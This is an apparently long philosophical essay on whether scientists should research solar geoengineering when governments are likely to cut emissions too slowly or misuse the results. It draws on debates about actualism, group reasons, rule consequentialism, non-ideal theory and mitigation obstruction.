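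Frank Jackson defended this gap between groups and their members in a 1987 essay, *Group Morality*. If everyone in heavy traffic is driving too fast, the drivers together ought to slow down, but anyone who slowed down alone would cause a crash, so each of them ought to keep up with the others. This is like his and Pargetter's treatment of the professor, except that only the drivers together can take the better option.

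The claim that governments ought to cut emissions is true because the cuts are worth making whether or not scientists do any research, not because of the joint "ought".

Jedenheim Edling formulates a weaker but more tempting inference, the Simple Principle: if a group has a reason to do something, each member has a reason to do their part. This principle implies that Slice has a reason to cut, though other reasons could easily outweigh it.

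Dietz rejects even this. He does think that groups have reasons of their own, because the alternatives fail to explain why the industrialists shouldn't both refuse. We can't say that each of them ought to release the chemical, since doing so alone would be catastrophic. We can't always say that one should have persuaded the other, since both may be too stubborn to listen. And it isn't enough to say that a joint release would have been a good thing to happen, because the two of them could have brought it about. But in his view I have a reason to do my part only if the others will do theirs. He adds that a group's reasons to do good never make a difference to what its members ought to do. This is an understandable view, because if Patch is going to stitch, the patient's life already gives Slice enough reason to cut.

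Stating a principle is also different from making a proposal. Estlund's requirement to build certain institutions and comply with them can hold as a principle even if people would never comply. But someone who *proposes* that we build and comply normally implies that people are likely to comply, since building would otherwise be pointless or worse. Similarly, a scientific academy that recommended "research alongside rapid emission cuts" would lead its readers to expect the cuts to happen. If the academy doesn't expect that, it ought to add what scientists should do without them.

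### Acting as part of a good pattern

In *What Pedro Could Do*, Woodard thinks people can have a reason to do their part even when others won't do theirs. His example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Pedro will shoot twenty hostages unless Jim shoots one of them, in which case Pedro will let the other nineteen go. Jim has a strong reason to shoot, because that would save nineteen people. He also seems to have a strong reason not to, and Woodard asks where that reason comes from.

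The usual answer is that Jim has a special responsibility for what he himself does. Woodard asks us to replace Pedro with a runaway trolley that will kill all twenty unless Jim shoots one. Jim is just as responsible for his own acts as before, yet it is less troubling to say that he should shoot. Woodard explains this by noting that Pedro, unlike the trolley, could spare everyone. By refusing to shoot, Jim would do his part in the best pattern of action that he and Pedro could perform, in which nobody shoots anybody. Woodard thinks this gives Jim a reason to refuse.

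Woodard argues against the suggestion that Pedro's case differs from a trolley case only because Pedro would be committing murder. He imagines a Pedro who would still murder the twenty, but whom a hidden mechanism would stop if he tried to spare them. Jim's reasons in this case seem different from his reasons in the original. If so, what other people could do matters in itself, and Enoch is wrong to treat their conduct like any other fact about the situation.

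One worry is that acting on such reasons is reckless. British drivers might have fewer accidents abroad if everyone in Britain drove on the right, but it would be crazy for one driver to start doing so alone. Regan avoids this problem by recognising such reasons only among people willing to co-operate. Woodard instead says that the driver has a reason to drive on the right, as part of the pattern in which everyone does, and a much stronger reason not to, because of the consequences of driving into oncoming traffic. Hayward's *Doing Our "Best"?* similarly recommends that utilitarians accept both kinds of reason as fundamental, because altruists who each do the best they can individually often achieve less than altruists who think as a team.

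On Woodard's view, the researcher has a reason to supply her results, because doing so is her part in the best pattern of action open to her and the minister. She also has a reason not to, because the minister would misuse them. Woodard leaves open how to weigh such reasons. One simple way would be to measure each by the difference the research makes. In the table for scientists and governments, research adds 4 if governments behave well and subtracts 20 if they don't. On this measure, she ought to go ahead only if each point of benefit from good conduct counts more than five times as much as each point of harm from misuse.

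Patterns can also count against the research, because it is essential to the pattern in which governments misuse it as well as part of the one in which they use it well. Woodard suggests that refusing to contribute to a bad pattern can be worthwhile in itself, which may be what people mean when they worry about complicity. A theory of reasons based on patterns has to explain which patterns matter, and Woodard grants that this is hard.

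Our reaction to Jim's case may also depend more on the horror of shooting someone than Woodard allows. Suppose a friend wants to borrow your car tonight. He could stay sober but won't. Lending him the car may well be part of the best pattern of action open to the two of you, but few people would feel at all inclined to lend it. If that pattern gives you any reason to lend the car, the reason is very weak, and the researcher's decision is more like lending the car than refusing to shoot a hostage.

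### Rules that would be best for everyone

Rule consequentialism gives good patterns of conduct a more central place. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if the best rules forbid it. The best rules are those that would have the best expected consequences if about nine in ten people in each new generation absorbed them, counting the burdens of teaching them.

If scientists withheld useful knowledge whenever they distrusted a government, the world would lose a great deal of it, and many of their forecasts of misuse would be wrong or biased by their politics. A general rule of doing and publishing useful research would avoid this. It would also stop any one scientist from deciding for everyone what knowledge governments can be trusted with.

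The main objection is that following the best rules can be disastrous when others don't follow them, as it would be if Whiff pushed alone. The exception Woodard mentions is meant for such cases. In Hooker's version, it is a rule requiring people to prevent disasters even when that means breaking other rules.

The exception is hard to apply to solar geoengineering. A conflict over the global temperature or a severe termination shock would surely count as a disaster, so a researcher who expected one might have to hold back. But several degrees of warming that nothing offsets could be a disaster too. The rule that she should prevent disasters doesn't settle which of these she should worry about, so she has to predict what governments would do.

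A rule consequentialist could also choose rules that take into account the people who will ignore them. If one person in ten ignores the rules, sensible rules will cover how to deal with that person, and one of them might be "develop useful technology unless those who would control it are likely to misuse it". This is more plausible than a rule that ignores misuse, but a researcher who followed it would do roughly what an actualist would. Regan observes that in practice the rival forms of utilitarianism tend to converge like this, because their defenders keep adjusting them to avoid outlandish results.

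### The murderer at the door

Perhaps planning around someone's expected wrongdoing fails to respect them as a person who can choose. The most famous case for something like this view comes from Immanuel Kant, who in 1797 discussed a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether the friend he is hunting is inside. Kant held that if you can't avoid answering, you have to tell the truth, because truthfulness is a duty to everyone, whatever they will do with the truth.

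Suppose you lie and say that your friend has gone out. Unknown to you, he has just slipped out of the house, and the murderer turns away, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant also thought that you would share responsibility for the death. If you had told the truth, you would have done your duty, and the neighbours might have arrived in time to seize the murderer.

Many readers have found this appalling. Christine Korsgaard's 1986 paper *The Right to Lie* is more sympathetic to Kant, but still concludes that you may lie. Under one of Kant's formulas for the basic principle of morality, we must act only on principles that everyone could act on. Korsgaard argues that lying to the murderer passes this test. He is hiding his purpose and assumes that you don't know it, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers in his position. Under another formula, we must treat people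 as ends and never merely as means. This rules out the lie, because nobody can consent to a deception that works only if they don't know about it.

Korsgaard concludes that morality has two levels. The formula about ends describes an ideal for people living together on good terms. When someone tries to use your good conduct for evil, you may fall back on the less demanding formula, though you should still want a world where you never have to.

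The Kantian argument does apply to researchers' honesty. If a scientist exaggerated the dangers of aerosol injection so that ministers would keep cutting emissions, she would be treating them, and every voter who read her work, as people to manage instead of people who can weigh evidence. Korsgaard's exception wouldn't excuse her, because almost none of the people she deceived would be trying to use her honesty for evil.

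But a scientist who openly declines to do the research deceives nobody. Even on Kant's strict view, you may bolt the door against the murderer. Likewise, a scientist who refuses to make a technique usable need not be disrespecting the people who would have misused it.

A driver with a green light may assume that cars on the other road will stop, and traffic would hardly move if drivers couldn't assume this. Perhaps scientists may likewise presume that governments will do their duty, without investigating the character of every future minister. This seems right as a starting point, but a driver who sees a lorry about to run the red light has to brake, even though she has the right of way. Current projections of warming are about as easy to see as the lorry, so scientists can't simply presume that governments will cut emissions fast enough. Whether governments would misuse the research is much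 less clear, so scientists may still have some reason to presume that they won't.

### When optimism changes what people do

Sometimes people behave better because others treat them as if they will. A careless student may become careful once a teacher trusts her with the laboratory keys. An actualist can accept this without conceding anything to the possibilist, because it is a claim about what would happen if the teacher handed over the keys. The arguments about groups, patterns and respect differ because they are supposed to apply even when nothing the researcher does will make the government behave well.

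Estlund allows that acting as if people will behave better might sometimes improve them. But he thinks the probabilities should still guide what we do, and that plans based on false assumptions about people can be dangerous.

There is a good case for some optimistic advocacy. Politicians may refuse to consider a policy until enough respectable people ask for it, and predicting failure can help cause it, as when voters abandon a candidate because everyone calls her unelectable. But high ideals can leave people resigned or demoralised, as Brennan and Sayre-McCord point out and Estlund accepts. Optimism can also reduce pressure on a government. If scientists announce that they trust it to cut emissions, its officials may quote them to voters who were about to demand faster cuts.

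The size of the effect matters. Given the earlier values for responsible use and misuse, the research is worth doing only if the chance of responsible use is above two-thirds. Suppose the researcher puts it at 55%, and thinks that publicly presenting her work as half of a joint plan with rapid emission cuts would raise it to 65%. The expected value of the research would rise from −3.5 to −0.5. Her optimism would do some good, but she still ought not to do the research. If it instead raised the chance to 70%, the expected value would be +1 and she ought to go ahead.

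She also has to be careful not to claim to be confident in the government when she isn't, because she would be using a falsehood to influence people. She can honestly say that the government could use the results well, that it ought to, and that she will object loudly if it doesn't. She can also urge it to cut emissions without giving it any results to misuse, which may achieve much of the same good at less risk.

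Hoping that people will behave well is different from making it more likely. Estlund imagines Slice and Patch each doing their part on the off chance that the other will do the same. They save the patient, but he thinks each deserves blame for the gamble. Slice would have a much better defence if she had good evidence that seeing the open wound would prompt Patch to help. A researcher who publishes in the hope that governments will respond well needs the same kind of evidence that publication will prompt them to do so.

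## Arguments for research that expect governments to cut emissions too slowly

Many scientists want more research into solar geoengineering because they expect governments to cut emissions too slowly. They have no hope that the research will make governments behave better. Other arguments for research would hold even if every government did its duty from now on. Researchers need to know which kind of argument they are relying on, because an argument that works for well-behaved governments may fail for actual ones.

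### Full and partial compliance

Political philosophers call the two assumptions full and partial compliance. Under full compliance everyone does what morality requires, and under partial compliance some people don't. The distinction comes from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is mostly about which principles of justice would suit a society whose members all followed them. Rawls treated punishment, just war and resistance to unjust regimes as a separate part of the subject, because they arise only when somebody has done wrong. He thought philosophers should start with full compliance, since it shows what people in a less just society should aim for. Many philosophers now call the two parts ideal and non-ideal theory.

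Clark applies the distinction to the speed of the energy transition. Full compliance here means that governments, companies and voters do what it takes from now on to meet the Paris Agreement's goals, but it doesn't undo past emissions. Clark quotes a 2021 report by the US National Academies that mentions both assumptions. Some people want to explore other strategies because countries aren't doing enough, which assumes partial compliance. Others fear that even vigorous efforts would fall short, which is a worry about what would happen under full compliance.

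### Research in a world that cuts emissions fast enough

David Keith, a physicist who led Harvard's solar geoengineering research, argues in *What's the Least Bad Way to Cool the Planet?* (2021), a New York Times essay, that research would be worthwhile even if the world eliminated its emissions by about 2050. Warming is proportional to cumulative emissions, so temperatures would stop rising but would take thousands of years to fall. Heatwaves and storms would be worse than they are today, and the sea would keep rising for centuries. Cooling the planet this century would require removing carbon from the air, reflecting sunlight, or both.

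Keith, who founded a company that removes carbon, considers removal the safest path to permanent cooling, but it is slow. Removing enough carbon to cool the planet by one degree by mid-century would take an industry with a larger supply chain than global mining. About a hundred aircraft could produce the same cooling by spreading less than two million tons of sulphur a year to reflect sunlight. Keith therefore thinks that reflecting sunlight may do less environmental and social damage this century, but that nobody knows whether it would, because hardly anyone has compared the two.

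This argument depends on more good behaviour by governments than it seems to. The planet wouldn't cool by itself, so the aircraft would have to keep flying until carbon removal could take over. In a later essay, Keith and Hausfather estimate that removing enough carbon to reverse even 0.1°C of warming would cost tens of trillions of dollars. At that price, replacing half a degree of injected cooling would cost something like $100 trillion or more. Even if today's governments reached zero emissions by 2050, later governments would have to pay for this removal or keep injecting.

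Keith and Hausfather also point out that sulphur pollution from coal and shipping has been hiding about a third of the warming from carbon dioxide. Countries have cut this pollution by some 40% since 2006 because it kills people, and the cuts are exposing more of the warming. Keith and Hausfather don't advocate injection today. If policymakers decided they needed it, the essay recommends a small programme that would only replace the cooling lost through cleaner air, and would end as the world reached net zero and scaled up carbon removal.

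Another argument is that injection could allow a less disruptive energy transition. With more time, governments could retrain fossil fuel workers, find new industries for coal towns and work out how to run power grids on renewable energy. If these benefits were large enough, injection might change what governments morally ought to do. For example, using invented dates, they might be obliged to reach zero emissions by 2050 without injection but not until 2060 with it. A government that reached zero in 2060 would then be at fault only in the case without injection. Clark points out that this gives nobody a reason to slow down now, since the technique isn't ready and may never be.

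Both arguments assume that governments will cut emissions and use the research well, so neither settles what researchers should do if governments won't. Even if the research would do a lot of good in that case, it could do more harm than good if governments delay cuts and misuse it, and current projections of warming suggest that they will delay.

Keith's argument holds up better than the argument for a slower transition if governments only partly comply. If they don't comply, the carbon already in the air will remain and much more will be added, so there will be even more warming to offset. The argument for a slower transition depends on how governments would use the extra time. One government might use another ten years to retrain miners, while another might use them to open mines, and governments that are already too slow are inclined to delay even without a reason.

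Clark still finds it useful to ask what people should do under full compliance, because the answer gives them a goal and helps identify who is obstructing it. If the purpose of injection is to protect poor people from the warming that remains, anyone who uses it to let rich people keep emitting is acting wrongly.

### Horton and Keith's argument from the global poor

The best-known argument that assumes partial compliance comes from a 2016 chapter by Joshua Horton and David Keith, *Solar Geoengineering and Obligations to the Global Poor*. One of its critics, Hourdequin (2018), in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, outlines it in ten steps, which reduce to six:

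1. Climate change will hurt poor people most, because many of its worst effects fall on poorer regions and the people there have the least money to protect themselves.
2. It comes mainly from burning fossil fuels, which has mostly benefited the rich. This is unfair, so there is an obligation to reduce the harm to the most vulnerable countries.
3. Cutting emissions won't reduce this harm much in the near term, and the costs weigh more heavily on poor people, who spend a larger share of their money on energy.
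4. Adaptation, such as building sea walls, works locally and is expensive, so the places that need it most can afford it least.
5. Solar geoengineering is cheaper than adaptation and works globally, so it would protect poor countries even if richer ones paid for it and ran it.
6. It is therefore the most effective practicable way to limit near-term damage to poor countries, and there is an obligation to research it for their sake.

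Horton and Keith call this obligation *prima facie*, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it.

Much of the argument would hold even if governments did everything they should. Their expected failures matter most in the fourth step. If rich countries paid for sea walls in Bangladesh, it would matter much less that the people who need the walls can't afford them. Rich countries could also compensate poor people for higher energy prices, which would remove half of the third step. And if governments keep cutting emissions too slowly, the harm in the first step grows. Clark's shorter version of the argument starts from the prediction that they will, because three to five degrees of warming would make injection look far more attractive than 1.5 degrees would.

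The other half of the third step is that emission cuts do little in the near term. Horton first defended this claim in *One Good Reason Why the Left Should Give Geoengineering a Second Look* (2015), which said that at least 0.6°C of further warming would follow even if all carbon dioxide emissions stopped the next day. According to Keith's 2021 essay, however, temperatures level off when emissions stop. This makes rapid cuts more valuable than Horton's figure implied, but a weaker version of the step still holds, because levelling off doesn't help people whom the present temperature is already harming.

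The fifth step doesn't require rich countries to be generous. Horton and Keith suggest that countries using injection for their own sake might help poor countries as a "virtual by-product". Hourdequin doubts that countries unwilling to pay for adaptation would design injection with poor people in mind, and Clark asks why such countries would keep cutting emissions once they could cool the planet cheaply.

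There is some evidence for the by-product. According to Horton, the early climate models that showed disrupted monsoons simulated deliberately huge interventions, and later work with more realistic ones found every region closer to its preindustrial climate. Keith cites a study in which solar geoengineering reduced global economic inequality by about 25%. Clark cites a study suggesting that injection could increase malaria risk in some developing countries, but suspects that injection wouldn't have to be very good to be better for poor countries than unrelieved warming. That seems right for a sensible dose, but models take the pattern of injection as given, so they can't show which pattern self-interested governments would choose.

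### Tests for a response to injustice

A just world would have started cutting emissions long ago and would probably never need to reflect sunlight. Morrow and Svoboda (2016), in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, argue that this is no objection to doing so in the actual world. Some acts are possible only because somebody has done wrong or might do so, such as punishing a thief or protecting someone from an attack. Nobody would do these things if everyone behaved well, yet they are often right. (Estlund's concessive requirements have the same feature.)

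Morrow and Svoboda use a kind of non-ideal theory known as clinical theory, which Wiens also defends. Instead of describing a perfectly just society and measuring policies against it, its supporters pick out a clear injustice and look for something that would reduce it, rather as a doctor treats an illness without first defining perfect health. The injustice here is that emitters impose serious risks on people who did little to cause them. A response has to meet four conditions:

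- It would reduce or prevent the injustice.
- It is politically feasible.
- The harm and injustice it causes are not out of proportion to the good it does.
- No politically feasible alternative would be better from the standpoint of justice.

Proportionality rules out, for example, imprisoning a whole group of people because one of them has been attacking outsiders. Morrow and Svoboda admit that nobody yet has a good method for deciding the hard cases, and they don't want to reduce the test to a crude comparison of costs and benefits.

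The last condition prevents governments from excusing themselves too easily, because a difficult policy can still be feasible. An alternative is feasible if its advocates have the means to give it the effort it deserves and would then have a reasonable chance of success. The more injustice a policy would prevent, the more effort it deserves. So a minister who could pass a strong clean-energy law by using two years and most of her political capital can't call the law infeasible and fund injection instead. Morrow and Svoboda think this matters most when the only obstacle to a policy is the weakness or corruption of the people who ought to adopt it.

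Their verdicts differ a good deal between techniques:

| Technique | Support from clinical theory |
|---|---|
| Modest carbon removal alongside aggressive mitigation | Relatively strong, if costs fall |
| Carbon removal that lets poor countries emit more for a few decades | Cautious, until research shows that it can work |
| Small-scale reflection, such as lighter roofs | Fairly straightforward, but with little effect on the climate |
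| Powerful methods such as aerosol injection | Weak |

Carbon removal does well partly because it deals with the cause of the problem and its side effects are mostly local. Planting forests may displace people and spreading mineral dust may leave heavy metals in the soil, but neither is likely to alter rainfall on another continent. These harms grow with the scale of removal, so removal can't replace even moderate emissions cuts.

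The second row of the table, usually called overshoot, is more controversial. Poor countries need energy to grow, and rich ones won't pay for enough of it to be clean. Morrow and Svoboda therefore consider letting poor countries burn more fossil fuel until about 2050 and then removing the excess carbon by 2100. They think future generations would have an incentive to remove it because those generations would otherwise suffer the warming. But the cost would also give them a very large incentive not to, since Keith and Hausfather put it at tens of trillions of dollars for each tenth of a degree.

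The easiest ways to carry out aerosol injection are the hardest to justify. A few powerful states could probably deploy it without anyone else's agreement, but they would be deciding on rainfall and temperature for people who had no say, and would probably choose what suited themselves. Giving everyone affected a voice would be fairer, but they might never agree on when to start, how much to cool and when to stop.

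The need to end injection causes a similar problem. Injection becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, but a sudden stop would be dangerous, so a permissible programme has to wind down gradually. That is feasible only if governments cut emissions in the meantime, and they may be even less inclined to do so once injection has reduced the pressure on them.

If warming were severe enough, Morrow and Svoboda think stratospheric aerosol injection might be permissible even if it caused occasional droughts in some regions, provided it gave several billion people time to adapt. It would not be permissible if it dried out the Sahel to save North America and Western Europe a moderate amount of money on adaptation. If a few states acted without consulting the others, the benefits would have to be larger, to outweigh that injustice too.

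They nonetheless conclude that research into both carbon removal and solar geoengineering should continue. Someone can doubt that an acceptable policy exists and still want to find out whether one does. Svoboda and colleagues (2019), in *The potential for climate engineering with stratospheric sulfate aerosol*, go further and find a strong case for continued research, especially into how injection might reduce the injustice that emissions cause. But Morrow and Svoboda assume throughout that governments would use geoengineering only alongside mitigation and adaptation. Someone who expects governments to misuse the research will think this assumption leaves out the main problem.

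### Arming the future

In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article that revived interest in aerosol injection. Readers disagree about why he wrote it. *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (2012) argues that his main reason was the extra warming that cleaner air in developing countries would cause. Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, argues that Crutzen thought cutting greenhouse gases would be the best answer to that problem too. On this reading, he turned to injection only because he considered it "a pious wish" that governments would make the cuts.

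Gardiner reconstructs the resulting argument as follows. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress and there is little reason to expect more. Decades from now, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it. They won't be able to unless scientists have done the research, so scientists should start now and "arm the future".

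The argument is usually about what "we" may have to choose, and Gardiner objects that this word covers two groups of people. Those who would face the emergency mostly belong to later generations, while those who would cause it are alive now, especially in affluent countries, and could still prevent it. Preparing for an emergency is morally different when your own wrongdoing is going to cause it.

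Calling geoengineering the lesser evil can hide this difference. If a child is drowning in a pond, you shouldn't stop to ask how she got there. But if you expect that a child will fall in one day, it makes sense to ask how that could happen, because you could build a wall around the pond. For climate change, the wall might be a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap. If the emergency came anyway, geoengineering research wouldn't be the only preparation that could help. Gardiner suggests a reserve of solar panels ready for rapid use, or a strong international scheme for refugees.

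Gardiner also thinks that people who cause an emergency owe its victims more than a bad way out of it. They may owe the victims better alternatives, compensation, and perhaps a willingness to take some of the risks themselves. They would owe even more if they let the emergency develop partly because they knew that others could rescue themselves with geoengineering.

In a parody that illustrates the complaint, a family reasons that climate change may plunge the world into chaos, in which case they may have to fight or starve. Fighting is the lesser evil and can't be done well without preparation, so the parents should take their children out of school now and train them in combat and wilderness survival. Gardiner thinks a family that devoted itself to this would plausibly be evading its responsibilities. But much depends on the extent of the preparation. Nobody would object to storing a few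 tins of food, and solar geoengineering research, at about $44 million a year, is closer to that than to training children for combat. The parody would apply much better to a government that paid for research while giving up on mitigation.

Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, lays out the assumptions behind the argument to find out which objections undermine it. Gardiner's point about responsibility refutes the idea that research would be enough, but it doesn't seem to contradict any of these assumptions. Suppose a factory owner will keep poisoning a river. She ought to stop, but if she won't, she ought at least to warn the villages downstream. The warning doesn't excuse the poisoning, and her guilt is no reason to withhold it. In the same way, a generation that won't cut its emissions may have a conditional obligation to do the research, and still owe compensation.

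Svoboda (2015), in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, adds that the people who must respond to an emergency may not have caused it. For example, a small island state with tiny emissions might use injection to stay above water, and nobody could accuse it of exploiting its own failure to cut emissions.

Gardiner fears that even people who were right to use geoengineering might find that the choice had marred their lives, because they would have harmed innocent people. Svoboda thinks regret can account for this. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road has done nothing wrong, but we would think less of her if she felt no worse about it than a passer-by. Likewise, we can disapprove of someone who has no qualms about deploying injection, even if deploying it is right. This is a sensible account of how people should feel about deployment, but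 it does less to answer Gardiner's more practical complaint that the people now proposing research could still prevent the emergency.

Part of that complaint has weakened since Gardiner made it in 2010, because nobody can now prevent the emissions of the years since. Even the people most to blame for those emissions have to treat them as fixed and ask what to do about the resulting warming. The same isn't true of future emissions, which people can still prevent.

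### Who may treat the failure as fixed

Under the conditional obligation, somebody ought to do the research if emissions won't fall fast enough. Whether a particular person can go on to conclude that the research ought to be done depends on how much control they have over the failure to cut emissions. This is why Clark's fossil fuel executive can't take what fossil fuel executives will do as given when making plans.

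Clark compares this with a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, which requires an argument for a policy to work no matter who presents it or who hears it. In Cohen's example, a friend of the family may be giving good advice when they say, "Children should be with their parents, and you won't get your child back unless you pay, so you should pay." The same argument is outrageous coming from the kidnapper, because he makes the second premise true. Many people can reasonably say, "Emissions won't fall fast enough, so the world needs aerosol research," but the argument sounds quite different coming from an oil company.

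Clark puts the point a little too strongly, however. The executive can't treat her own company's conduct as fixed, but she has no more control over her competitors than anyone else does. Suppose her company is responsible for 1% of the expected shortfall in emission cuts. If she does everything she should, the other 99% will remain, and the case for research will be almost as strong as before. So she may well be right that the world needs the research, but she can't offer it as a substitute for cutting her company's emissions.

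The case of Professor Procrastinate bears on whether she may ever treat her own failure as fixed. A possibilist would say she may not. A securitist would say she may only if nothing she could intend now would change what her company does. Step-by-step actualism is more lenient, and would let her plan around her company's misconduct simply because it is going to happen. This may seem to let her off, and critics make the same complaint about the professor's case.

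Governments are in the executive's position on a larger scale. The British government, one of the biggest funders of the research, can take Chinese and American emissions largely as given, but not its own. It would be wrong to justify its research programme by pointing to targets that it was planning to miss. The programme might still be justified, since Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, but the government would have to meet its targets as well.

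Scientists in high-emitting countries are a harder case. A climate scientist in Massachusetts has one vote and perhaps a little influence, and if she gave up geoengineering research to campaign for a carbon tax, American emissions would probably be much the same. She can treat most of her country's failure as fixed, as Enoch's bystander can treat a lifeguard's refusal to jump in. She should still vote for faster cuts and defend them in public. If she advises the government, she has to be more careful, because she is then predicting the failure of the people she is advising. She should first tell them to cut emissions, and only then tell them what to study if they won't.

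Scientists in countries that emit very little can make the argument with a clear conscience. Physics World's *Developing nations must lead in solar geoengineering* reports on 12 scientists who argue that developing countries should lead the research, because they are the most vulnerable to climate change and have the most to gain or lose. But most of the experts, institutions and money are in the Global North, according to Scientific American, so the people with the best claim to treat governments' failure to cut emissions as fixed are often the least able to do the research. Rich countries could fund them, which would let better-placed people decide what to study, but the governments that paid would still be responsible for their own emissions.

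## Arguments against research that expect its results to be misused

Governments that fail to cut emissions fast enough may well misuse a technique for cooling the planet too. Many critics of solar geoengineering research argue from this prediction that scientists shouldn't do the research, because it would lead somebody to act wrongly later. Clark calls these "Anticipated Future Wrongdoing" arguments.

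The most common of these arguments concern mitigation obstruction, the use of geoengineering research to avoid or delay emission cuts. A few American politicians have given critics reason to worry about this. Clark quotes Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, who liked geoengineering's promise of dealing with global warming "for just a few billion dollars a year". Lamar Smith, who chaired the House science committee, noted that some scientists thought geoengineering could bring environmental benefits more cheaply than regulation. Clark thinks both men see geoengineering as a possible alternative to rapid emission cuts.

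Other critics worry about premature deployment. Clark cites the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, who fears "lock-in", in which research now makes it much more likely that someone will start injecting before it is safe. This could happen because once a programme has hired engineers and bought aircraft, some people's jobs depend on using the aircraft, and a minister who has spent a billion dollars on the programme might not want to announce that it achieved nothing.

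Research may also serve powerful states. In *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, Hourdequin argues that rich countries could gain power from climate engineering without ever deploying it. Countries with nuclear weapons influence their neighbours just by having them, and a country that could change the world's climate would have a similar advantage in climate negotiations. Hourdequin cites Wylie Carr and Christopher Preston's interviews with people from the South Pacific, the North American Arctic and sub-Saharan Africa. Many didn't reject geoengineering research outright, but their main concern was that climate engineering would further weaken the self-determination of vulnerable peoples. According to Lazard, the search for a strategic edge increasingly seems to drive the research itself, so this kind of harm could begin long before deployment.

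Stopping research would reduce some of these dangers more than others. A country can hardly threaten to change the climate unless somebody knows how. But the idea of cooling the planet cheaply is already public, and a politician can use it as an excuse to delay cutting emissions without any new results.

### When cutting emissions less is wrong

Critics often treat it as bad in itself if geoengineering research leads governments to cut emissions less. Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, asks why it would be. A town that builds a good sea wall can reasonably spend less on emergency shelters. Likewise, if geoengineering promised to be effective enough, it might justify some reduction in mitigation.

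Morrow compares the climate policies governments would choose after the research with a "baseline portfolio", the mix they would choose without further research. Research does harm in this way only if it leads them to a worse mix, which could happen if they reduced mitigation too much or planned the reduction badly. For example, a government that expected half a degree of cooling might let emissions add a full degree of warming. Or it might relax its targets in 2030 because it expected to start injection in 2045, and then discover that injection didn't work.

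A mix can also be worse in more than one way, and Morrow judges the alternatives from three ethical perspectives. A policy that reduced total damage might still be unjust if it protected rich countries and left poor ones with more drought. Morrow thinks it is hard to know in advance whether research would lead to a worse mix, and so recommends that researchers take precautions.

In *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard*, the legal scholar Reynolds defends reduced mitigation with the economics of substitutes. When a cheaper way to get a benefit becomes available, it usually makes sense to buy less of the expensive one, so cutting emissions less in response to geoengineering could benefit both people and the environment. The economic point is correct, but stratospheric aerosol injection is only a partial substitute for cutting emissions, because it doesn't address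 ocean acidification and someone has to keep it going.

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that solar geoengineering shouldn't delay mitigation, but *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction* (Clark 2025) shows that they mean different things by this. Some people object only to emissions above the level that would be cost-effective or best overall once solar geoengineering is available. Others object to any emissions above the level that would have been right without it. In one economic model that Clark cites, adding solar geoengineering raises the best level of total emissions by about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Only the second group would call those extra emissions wrongful delay.

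There is also the prediction of what governments would do without the research. Suppose, with invented dates, that governments ought to reach zero emissions by 2050 if they don't have injection, but would actually reach it in 2080. With injection, the best date would be 2060. Whether research has "delayed" mitigation then depends on the comparison:

| When governments reach zero after the research | Later than they would have without it (2080)? | Later than is best with injection (2060)? | Later than would be right without injection (2050)? |
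|---|---|---|---|
| 2055 | No | No | Yes |
| 2070 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2090 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Governments that reached zero emissions in 2070 would be acting wrongly by either moral standard, but the research would have brought the date forward from 2080. A scientist who wants to know what harm her work would do should start with 2080, the date expected without it. The moral standards are more useful for deciding what to demand of governments. Even a delay to 2090 wouldn't prove that the research had made things worse, since by Morrow's test the cooling might make up for the delay.

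Clark argues against using injection to slow the transition, even if economic models recommend it. Supporters often compare injection to painkillers, which are worth taking even though they don't cure the injury. Clark points out that Purdue Pharma sold its opioid painkiller as a way for injured people to keep working. The longer they worked, the worse their injuries became and the more of the drug they needed.

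Something similar could happen with injection. If governments used it to justify emitting more, later generations would have to keep injecting until they had removed the extra carbon, or face termination shock. Clark calls this intergenerational addiction. Clark cites an estimate that removing 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year with machines that filter the air would take about 300 exajoules of energy, more than half of what the world uses today. People could otherwise use that energy for homes, schools and hospitals.

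This is a good reason for governments not to plan a slower transition, but less clearly a reason to avoid research. Governments that are already too slow will leave later generations with a lot of carbon to remove in any case, and without injection those generations would have to endure the warming while removing the carbon. Clark doesn't conclude that scientists should stop the research.

### Two tests for assumptions about governments

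Predictions about governments are easy to adjust to suit a conclusion, so Clark proposes that the assumptions in an argument about research should be consistent and roughly accurate. To be consistent, the argument shouldn't assume good behaviour at one step and bad behaviour at another without a reason.

Arguments about what scientists should do now fail the accuracy test if they support research by assuming that governments will do their duty, or oppose it by assuming that governments are about to cut emissions fast enough. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* reports that UNEP expects warming to pass 1.5°C in the coming years and perhaps to peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. According to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Pact* (2026), the UN's climate conference in Antalya, COP31, closed on 22 November 2026 without a pact, after two extra days of talks, because negotiators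 couldn't agree on fossil fuels. A failed conference doesn't prove much about future emissions, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden improvement.

Consistency is harder to judge, because the same motive can lead to different behaviour when the options change. Imagine a government that spends money only when its own country gains more than it pays. It has three possible projects, with these invented values:

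| Project | Cost to the government | Gain to its own country | Gain to poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea walls in poor countries | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Aerosol injection | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Further emission cuts, without injection | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Further emission cuts, with injection | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The government won't pay for the sea walls. Without injection, it will make the further cuts, because they bring it 10 and cost it 8. Once it has injection, the cuts bring it only 5, so it will inject and abandon the cuts. These predictions are consistent, since the government is equally selfish throughout.

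### Hourdequin's criticism of Horton and Keith

In their argument about the global poor, Horton and Keith assume that rich countries won't pay for enough adaptation in poor ones. Hourdequin asks why countries that care so little about poor people would put them first when developing injection.

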